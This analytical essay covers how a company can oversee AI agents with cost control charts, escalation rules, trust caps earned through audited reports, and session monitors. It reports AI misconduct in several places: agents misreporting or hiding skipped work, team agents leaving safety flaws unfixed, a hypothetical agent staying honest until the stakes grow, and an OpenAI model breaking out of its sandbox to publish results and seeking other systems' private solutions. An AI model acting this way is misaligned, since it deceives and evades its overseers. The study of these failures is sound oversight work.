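A limit on single batches can miss a decline that is small in each batch but persistent. The cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the small excesses. After each batch, the company calculates

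*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ − *k*),

where *x*ᵢ is the batch's estimated cost per sound module and *k* is an allowance. The sum starts at zero and can't fall below it, so a run of cheap batches doesn't build up credit that hides later trouble. The alarm sounds when *S* passes a threshold *h*.

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* puts the allowance, *k*, halfway between the normal level and the level the user wants to detect quickly. The plan is $20 per module, and a cost of $22 would be a 10% overrun, so the company sets *k* at $21. It sets *h* at $5.

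| Batch | Sound in a sample of ten | Estimated cost per sound module | Running excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | $18.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | $20.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | $23.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 6 | $27.8 | 9.6 |

The third batch adds $2.8 and the fourth $6.8, so the alarm sounds at batch four.

Each estimate rests on only ten checks. With six passes in ten, the true cost per sound module in the fourth batch could plausibly be anything from $20 to $53. The alarm would still have sounded with seven passes, which would have made the sum 5.6, but not with eight.

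To see how often chance alone sets off the alarm, suppose every module has a five-in-six chance of being sound. The agent then produces an average of 50 sound modules per $1,000, as planned. The table compares this agent with one whose modules are sound only 70% of the time.

| Threshold | False alarm within four batches (agent on plan) | Alarm within four batches (70% sound) |
|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | 64% | 98% |
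| $5 | 32% | 90% |
| $10 | 8% | 67% |

The $2.50 threshold would have triggered an alarm one batch earlier in the migration, but it doubles the false alarms. The $10 threshold would not have triggered one yet. Checking 20 modules per batch instead of 10 would cut the false alarm rate at the $5 threshold from 32% to about 10%, for another $150 a batch.

Because the false-alarm rate is 32%, the first response should be cheap. The company could pause new work and check 20 more modules from the fourth batch for $300. If 16 passed, the batch would have 22 passes in 30 checks, or about $22.70 per sound module. The sum would drop to 4.5, and work could resume.

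Over a longer series, a higher threshold is a better bargain. *XCHART Statement*, a page of documentation for the statistics software SAS, lists average waiting times with thresholds measured in standard deviations of the monitored quantity. The figures here use an allowance of half a standard deviation:

| Threshold | Observations before a false alarm | Observations to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
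|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 335 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 931 | 10.4 |

Lowering the threshold from 5 to 3 detects a real problem four observations sooner, but makes false alarms about eight times as frequent. A threshold of 5 is impractical for the company. With ten checks per batch, one standard deviation is about $3.40, so the company would have to wait for an excess of $17, and the migration has fewer than seven batches. A company that ran many migrations could monitor them as one series and be much stricter about false alarms.

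The textbook chapter has two more suggestions that suit the migration. The first is to run an ordinary chart with a limit for single observations alongside the sum, because it detects large, sudden shifts slightly faster. The second is to restart the sum at half the threshold after a stoppage, in case the repair didn't work. In the chapter's example, this restart cuts the average delay in detecting a shift from 10.4 observations to 6.35 and makes false alarms only slightly more frequent.

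### Triggers that the agent raises

Some problems are visible only to the agent, at least at first. It may find that a module's instructions have two possible meanings, or that the next step would touch a system nobody mentioned. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) propose giving an agent a "delegation envelope", a range of actions authorised in advance. The agent acts freely inside the envelope, asks at its boundary, and outside it either escalates to someone with authority or does nothing.

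An action is inside the envelope only if it fits what the principal asked for, rests on admissible evidence, follows a permitted procedure and falls within the agent's authority. In one example, an employee's agent has to rebook a trip because a meeting has moved. The agent may hold a fare and draft a notification on its own if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. If the increase is close to that cap, it asks first. It needs approval to buy a ticket or change an international itinerary.

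The agent often can't be certain that an action passes all four tests, so Armesto and Kolb let the required confidence rise with the stakes. The agent may take action *a* if

Pr(all four tests hold) ≥ *α*(*R*(*a*)),

where *R*(*a*) measures how serious the action is and *α* never decreases as *R* grows. They also point out that steps can be acceptable one at a time and forbidden together. A company may let someone draft a payment or approve one, but not do both for the same payment.

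For the migration, the envelope could include rewriting modules and running tests on copies of the data. The agent would ask before changing a component that many modules share. Deleting an old module or writing to the live customer database would be outside the envelope.

The proposal is conceptual, with no experiment, but it includes useful measures. Escalation recall is the share of cases needing escalation in which the agent escalated before acting. An agent that escalates everything has perfect recall but saves nobody any work. Escalation precision is the share of the agent's escalations that changed the outcome or confirmed that approval was necessary.

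*Act or Escalate?* (2026) treats the decision as a comparison of costs. If a wrong action costs *w*, a question costs *l*, and the agent thinks it is right with probability *p*, it should ask when (1 − *p*) × *w* is greater than *l*, or

*p* < 1 − *l*/*w*.

If a question takes $15 of an engineer's time and a wrong guess costs $100 to repair, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 85% sure. But an agent that is right 70% of the time and believes it is right 95% of the time will never ask. *Act or Escalate?* reports this failure in overconfident models, and also reports that underconfident models hand over decisions they could have made. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies a weaker model that keeps a running estimate of its own chance of success and defers to a stronger model when deferring looks better. In simulations, the method failed when the estimates were badly calibrated.

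The company can't rely on the agent's triggers alone, because they fail in the same cases as its reports. An agent won't raise an alarm about twelve skipped modules if it doesn't know it skipped them or is hiding the fact. Agents that do give up tend to do so late, as the BAGEN experiments showed. The meter, the audits and the block on irreversible steps have to work without the agent's cooperation.

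### Teams that see a problem and leave it

Several agents working together may be no more likely to raise an alarm than one. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that teams did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethical ones. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

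In the main experiment, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, because catching that many cases in the test data would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With Opus 4.7 it was 36 points lower, and with Sonnet 4.6 the gap was about one point.

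A model then read the transcripts. Teams tested the whole program on real data less often than single agents did, so they were less likely to notice that it was missing patients. Team agents that did notice were also less likely to attempt a repair. Some said that a colleague should fix the problem, some argued that it didn't need fixing, and some signed off without mentioning it. Statistically, differences in testing, discovery and repair accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. This doesn't prove that these behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed them and did not assign them.

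In a second experiment, agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. The table shows how much each arrangement improved on the ordinary team, averaged over five models:

| Arrangement | Sepsis cases caught | Recommendations free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| A safety lead | +26 points | +2 points |
| A written safety specification | +15 points | +5 points |
| Both | +32 points | +9 points |
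| Group chat | +13 points | +4 points |
| A single agent instead of a team | +24 points | +12 points |

The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could change any file. Combining this role with a specification written by the manager worked most reliably. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

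In one arrangement, Srinivasan and colleagues told every coder to escalate any safety concern to the manager. This is close to an agent-raised trigger, and it did not reliably close the gap. A coder that tests only its own part may never have a concern to escalate. For the migration, the company should make one agent responsible for running the invoice comparison on the assembled system, and let it repair any module and contact the engineer directly. The company should still run its own end-state check, because the evidence comes only from Claude models, and testing and repair explained much less of the gap in the news experiment.

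### Bad news in human projects

People also fail to pass on bad news, and their managers fail to act on it. Keil, Mann and Rai (2000), in *Why Software Projects Escalate*, surveyed professionals who audit information systems and estimated that 30% to 40% of information systems projects show some "escalation of commitment". The term means continuing with a failing course of action, which is nearly the opposite of escalating a problem to someone else.

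A failing project can continue because staff conceal bad news from their superiors (the "mum effect") or because the superiors hear it and carry on (the "deaf effect"). California began its child-support system in 1992 with a $75.5 million contract and a 1995 deadline. The state cancelled it in November 1997 after spending $100 million, when estimates of the final cost had reached $345 million.

The best predictor of escalation in the survey was the "completion effect", the pull of a project that seems nearly finished. On its own, it correctly classified over 70% of projects. An inflated progress report hides the problem and, because of this effect, also makes stopping feel more wasteful. A manager who believes 240 modules are done will find it harder to stop than one who believes 180 are.

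Closer scrutiny can backfire with people. For *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (2014), Keil, Smith and colleagues conducted 118 interviews about nine audited projects in one US state's government. On some projects, the team thought the audits were unfair and began to report defensively. The auditors took this for deception or incompetence and looked harder, which made the team even more defensive. The agent may not resent an audit, but the engineers who supervise it might, and much of the company's bad news comes through them. Managers who ignore warnings make this worse. Charalambos Iacovou, a co-author of the study, told Carrier Management (2014) that they risk "a climate of silence".

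### Setting limits before the money is spent

Handing the decision to a language model may or may not help. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, had OpenAI's o4-mini play an executive who invests $10 million in one of two divisions and later divides another $20 million between them. When its first choice had done badly, the model gave that division only $4.65 million on average, so it was willing to cut its losses. But when two copies of the model discussed the decision as equals, they escalated their commitment in 99.2% of trials. With one copy deciding and the other advising, the rate was 46.2%. The model is old and the exact rates may not carry over, but a panel of agents is a doubtful choice for deciding whether to continue a migration.

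Limits set in advance have better support. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways of getting people to respond to evidence that a project is failing. The three most effective were setting minimum targets and changing course if the project missed them, making failure less threatening, and judging people by how they made decisions rather than by the results. Lee, Keil and Kasi (2012), in *The Effect of an Initial Budget and Schedule Goal*, cite earlier evidence that publicly announcing a limit on resources also makes people less willing to continue a failing project. In a study of a working organisation, Dunegan found conditional support for separating the person who started a project from the one who decides whether to continue it.

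Before spending anything, the company could announce a target of 160 sound modules for the first $4,000 and a ceiling of $12,000 for the whole migration, including checks. With 160 sound modules, the forecast total would be $10,000, leaving $2,000 for checks. The audit's estimate of 180 meets the target, but the margin of error extends down to 144, which is another reason to pay for the extra checks in the fourth batch. If spending reaches the ceiling, the migration ends unless a manager who didn't commission it approves a new budget based on new evidence.

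A spending ceiling will sometimes stop a project that one more payment would have finished. The company can weigh that risk calmly at the start, before it has spent anything or been told that the work is nearly done.

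## Giving an agent more authority as its record grows

Suppose the company finishes its migration and wants an agent to maintain the new system. After each change, the agent reports that the change works, and the change goes live if the company accepts the report. Checking a report costs $15. As the agent's reports prove accurate, the company would like to stop checking them, first for small changes and later for larger ones.

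Under staged trust, the company acts on an unchecked report only if the possible loss is no more than a limit *B*. The company has to choose *B* by judgement at the start of a job, but can calculate it once it has a record of checked reports.

### From clean checks to a cap

Say the company checks *n* randomly chosen reports and finds none false. The formula for catching at least one false claim also works in reverse. The 95% upper bound on the share of false reports is the value of *p* at which a clean record, with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, has only a 5% chance. This is

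1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 60 clean checks the bound is 5%, and after 300 it is 1%.

Now suppose the company will accept an average loss of $100 per task from false reports, and that a false report loses the whole stake. The average loss is the false-report rate times the stake, so the cap is

*B* = $100 / (3/*n*) = $100 × *n*/3.

That gives $2,000 after 60 clean checks and $10,000 after 300. Each clean check costs $15 and raises the cap by about $33.

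The cap is based on the assumption that a check always exposes a false report. If checks expose only half of the false reports they examine, the bound doubles and 60 clean checks support a cap of $1,000.

The agent that did the migration would start much lower. Ten of the 40 modules the company sampled were faulty. If each module counts as one report, the upper bound is about 39% and the cap is about $260, which might cover a change to date formatting but not to the invoices.

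### What a failure does to the cap

One false report among the *n* checks raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.74/*n*. The cap after 60 checks falls from $2,000 to about $1,260, and the cap after 300 falls from $10,000 to about $6,320. Both are cuts of 37%, but the company needs about 35 more clean checks to restore the $2,000 cap and about 175 to restore the $10,000 one.

When an agent has failed many checks, outweighing those failures is very expensive. The migration agent has ten failures on its record and would need about 300 more clean checks, costing $4,500, to earn a $2,000 cap. An agent with no record could earn the same cap with $900 of checks, so the company might do better to replace the migration agent.

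If a company wipes an agent's record after each failure and starts counting again, it will eventually promote an agent that misreports 5% of the time. Such an agent will produce 60 clean checks in a row after about 410 checks, on average. Trying many agents has the same effect. If 20 agents each misreport 5% of the time, there is a 61% chance that at least one of them passes 60 checks without a failure. A company that picks the best performer from a group of agents should check it again before raising its cap.

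The formula also treats all false reports alike. If the transcript suggests deception, the company should suspend the cap until it understands what happened.

### The Bayesian version

A principal usually has some opinion of an agent before the first check. In the Bayesian version, the principal expresses this opinion as a number of imaginary earlier reports, *a* of them false and *b* true. After *n* real checks, of which *k* found a false report, the probability that the next report is false is

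(*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

Setting *a* and *b* to 1 treats every false-report rate as equally likely at the start, as in Laplace's rule of succession. A more sceptical principal could start from the 37% rate of faulty reports that Yang and colleagues found in ordinary coding sessions. Giving that figure the weight of ten reports sets *a* to 3.7 and *b* to 6.3. The table shows the cap for the same accepted loss of $100 per task.

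| Record | 95% upper bound | Open-minded start (1 and 1) | Sceptical start (3.7 and 6.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 checks, none false | $2,000 | $6,200 | $1,890 |
| 60 checks, one false | $1,260 | $3,100 | $1,490 |
| 300 checks, none false | $10,000 | $30,200 | $8,380 |
| 300 checks, one false | $6,320 | $15,100 | $6,600 |

The first column is lower than the second because it uses a pessimistic value for the false-report rate, while the Bayesian columns use the average over the values that remain plausible. One failure halves the open-minded principal's cap but lowers the sceptic's by only about a fifth, because the sceptic expected some failures.

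The starting opinion still matters after many checks if all of them are clean. The open-minded cap is more than three times the sceptical one both after 60 clean checks and after 300. The company should therefore write down its starting opinion before it sees the results. I would be wary of the open-minded start, given the published rates of false reports. The other two columns are close enough that the simpler rule of 3/*n* will do.

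### Graduated authority

Tomašev and colleagues propose a broader system of this kind in their framework for delegation. They separate reputation, an agent's public and verifiable history, from trust, a threshold that each principal sets privately for a given task. Under what they call graduated authority, a low-trust agent works under mandatory oversight and a cap on the value of its transactions, while one with a strong reputation works with little intervention.

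An agent can easily inflate a single score by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Suppose an agent has 300 clean checks, 270 on formatting changes and 30 on database changes. The whole record supports a cap of $10,000, but the 30 database checks support only $1,000, so the cap for database work should be $1,000. One remedy in the framework is to replace the score with signed credentials, each attesting to the agent's reliability in one kind of task.

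Access to systems would follow the same pattern. The agent could hold standing permissions for routine work that is easy to undo. For high-stakes work, it would receive access only for the duration of the task, with a person's approval where appropriate. It could pass on to a subagent only the part of that access the subagent needs. If the agent's reputation suddenly dropped, a program would cancel access for the agent and everything working under it. Some checks, such as those on financial transactions, would stay compulsory for every agent.

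This is a proposal, and Tomašev and colleagues did not test whether it reduces losses. They also don't specify how much authority a given amount of good work should earn. The cap formula is one way to set that amount, but it needs new checks to keep coming in. If the company stops checking once it has raised the cap, the record will soon cover only work from months ago. If it checks one change in ten, getting 60 new checks takes 600 changes.

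### The case for starting small

Partners who don't know each other can start with little at stake, so that an early betrayal does little harm, and do most of their business later if the partnership survives. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models two partners who set the stakes together and then each decide whether to cooperate or betray. Neither knows whether the other is the kind of partner who would betray. Watson shows that the stakes start small in the only equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that neither partner gains by leaving) that satisfies a strong condition on renegotiation. A related paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, finds that good partners can cooperate in this way however pessimistic they are about each other at first.

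However, a bad partner who is patient may act honestly while the stakes are low and cheat once they rise. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) describes how someone becomes credible by consistently supplying accurate information, and when they benefit from exploiting that credibility.

If the stakes grow too quickly, a dishonest agent has a reason to behave well until they are large. Suppose a dishonest contractor can steal the whole stake once, values a dollar next month at 80 cents today, and, for simplicity, earns nothing for honest work. If the stake is $100 now and will be $500 next month, waiting is worth $400 to him, so he behaves perfectly this month and the principal learns nothing about his honesty. If the stake will be only $110 next month, waiting is worth $88, so he steals the $100 now and the principal learns that he is dishonest while losing only that amount.

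A principal can gain something from a bad agent's good behaviour while it lasts. Baghirov (2021), in *Gradualism in a principal-agent interaction*, analyses a three-period game in which a principal, such as an official hiring a firm for a public project, probably faces a bad agent, meaning one with different aims. The bad agent does what the principal wants in the early periods to protect its reputation. The principal does best by starting with small stakes and raising them just fast enough to leave the bad agent indifferent between keeping its reputation and using it up. In online experiments, principals earned more when the stakes started small than when they were equal in every period. *Starting small to communicate* (2020) studies a game in which one party supplies information and the other may secretly want to act against the supplier's interests. When the potential conflict is greater,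 the stakes start smaller and grow faster.

Giving an agent too little authority at first, relative to the next stage, can backfire. In *Building rational cooperation on their own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson had pairs of people play a cooperation game twice, with a fixed total stake divided between the two rounds. Pairs earned the most when somewhat more than a third of the stake was in the first round. When the second round is much larger, more people who intend to defect cooperate in the first round to look trustworthy. Early cooperation then predicts less, and defecting later is more tempting. The participants were people playing for small sums, so the proportions are at most a loose guide for the company, but a jump from $2,000 to $10,000 is much steeper than the one that worked best.

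The danger remains with AI agents if a few of them have an aim they could pursue only with more authority, even though agents collect no wages and most may have no plan to betray anyone. Suppose one agent in ten has such an aim and reports accurately while the stakes are low. Both kinds of agent then produce clean records on small tasks, so after 60 clean checks, or 6,000, the chance that the company has the bad kind is still one in ten. If the bad kind would betray the company on the first $10,000 task, the expected loss on that task is $1,000, ten times what the company agreed to accept.

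A record of small changes can also make the agent look more reliable than it is, simply because large changes tend to be harder. The company could have the agent rehearse large changes on a copy of the system, where a false report does little damage.

### When a record stops being evidence

The cap calculation assumes that the next report comes from the same pool as the checked ones. This assumption fails when the agent takes on a different kind of task, even if the stakes stay the same. Rauch and Watson (1999), in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, consider buyers in rich countries who place trial orders with suppliers in poorer ones. The buyer learns more from a trial order when it closely resembles the goods the buyer eventually wants. In their model, the buyer can invest at once, run a trial, or look for another supplier. The buyer rejects the least promising suppliers, invests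 immediately in the most promising, and runs trials with those in between. Trials also make more sense when finding another supplier is expensive.

A trial on formatting changes carries little risk for the company. But it is uninformative if the real job is billing, because an agent's failures can be concentrated in certain tasks, as Claude Opus 5's were in Microsoft's tests.

A new version of the model is in effect a new supplier, so the cautious response is to reset the count to zero. If the company has reason to think the versions are similar, it could count each old check as a tenth of a new one, so that 300 clean checks become 30 and the cap falls from $10,000 to $1,000. The fraction is a guess, and a large change in how the model works would justify a smaller fraction. Rauch and Watson point out that existing suppliers have an advantage over new ones because the buyer already knows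 they are good. The company could likewise keep using the old version for work above the new version's cap, if the provider still offers it.

Checks that the agent can recognise are weak evidence about the reports that nobody checks.

Running many copies of one agent adds the risk that they all fail together, which Tomašev and colleagues discuss as "cognitive monoculture". Suppose 100 copies each handle a task with $2,000 at stake, and each has a 5% chance of a false report. If the copies fail independently, the loss exceeds $20,000 only about 1% of the time. If they all fail together, perhaps because they misread the same new date format, the company has a 5% chance of losing $200,000. The expected loss is $10,000 in both cases, so a cap per task can't prevent the larger loss. The company needs a second cap on the total at stake across all the copies.

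A record also provides less evidence than the number of checks suggests when the same causes affect many of the results. Sixty clean checks from one mid-month week provide no evidence about how the agent handles the month-end closing of the accounts, whether one copy of the agent did the work or sixty did.

### How OpenAI withdrew and restored access

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave an internal model access to its systems, took the access away and then restored it. The model was built to work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI allowed limited internal use under monitoring, during which the model misbehaved in ways that the existing evaluations had not captured.

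In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. But the model followed the contest's rules, which called for a public pull request, and left its sandbox (the closed environment meant to block outside access) to open one. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but that couldn't make the results private again, because other participants had already seen it and six later record-setting entries cite it.

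Earlier models had met the same kind of barrier and given up, which partly explains the sandbox's good record. That record was therefore poor evidence of how the sandbox would hold against a more persistent model. A company that changes models should expect the past records of its own safeguards to be similarly poor evidence, even if it has not changed the safeguards.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. OpenAI concludes that judging each action separately is not enough, because each can look acceptable on its own.

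OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes before restoring it. It turned the observed failures into new evaluations. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to retain them. It added a monitor that follows each whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also gave users better tools for inspecting what the model had done.

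OpenAI tested the new monitoring system by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited internal access. Several weeks later, it reported that there had been no serious circumvention since.

This is the right order for rebuilding trust, but the evidence for the last step is thin. OpenAI doesn't give the number of replays. Even if there were 20 with no severe misses, the 95% upper bound on the rate of severe misses in such cases would be about 14%. The replays also came from known incidents, so they could show that the safeguards catch old failures but not that they would catch new ones. The model may not have attempted the same thing in each replay, either. The quiet weeks since then are more relevant because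 they come from actual use, but some problems may have gone unnoticed.

Before restoring access, OpenAI also trained the model further and added a monitor that could interrupt it. Those weeks are evidence about the model and the monitor together, so OpenAI would have to start a new record if it removed the monitor.
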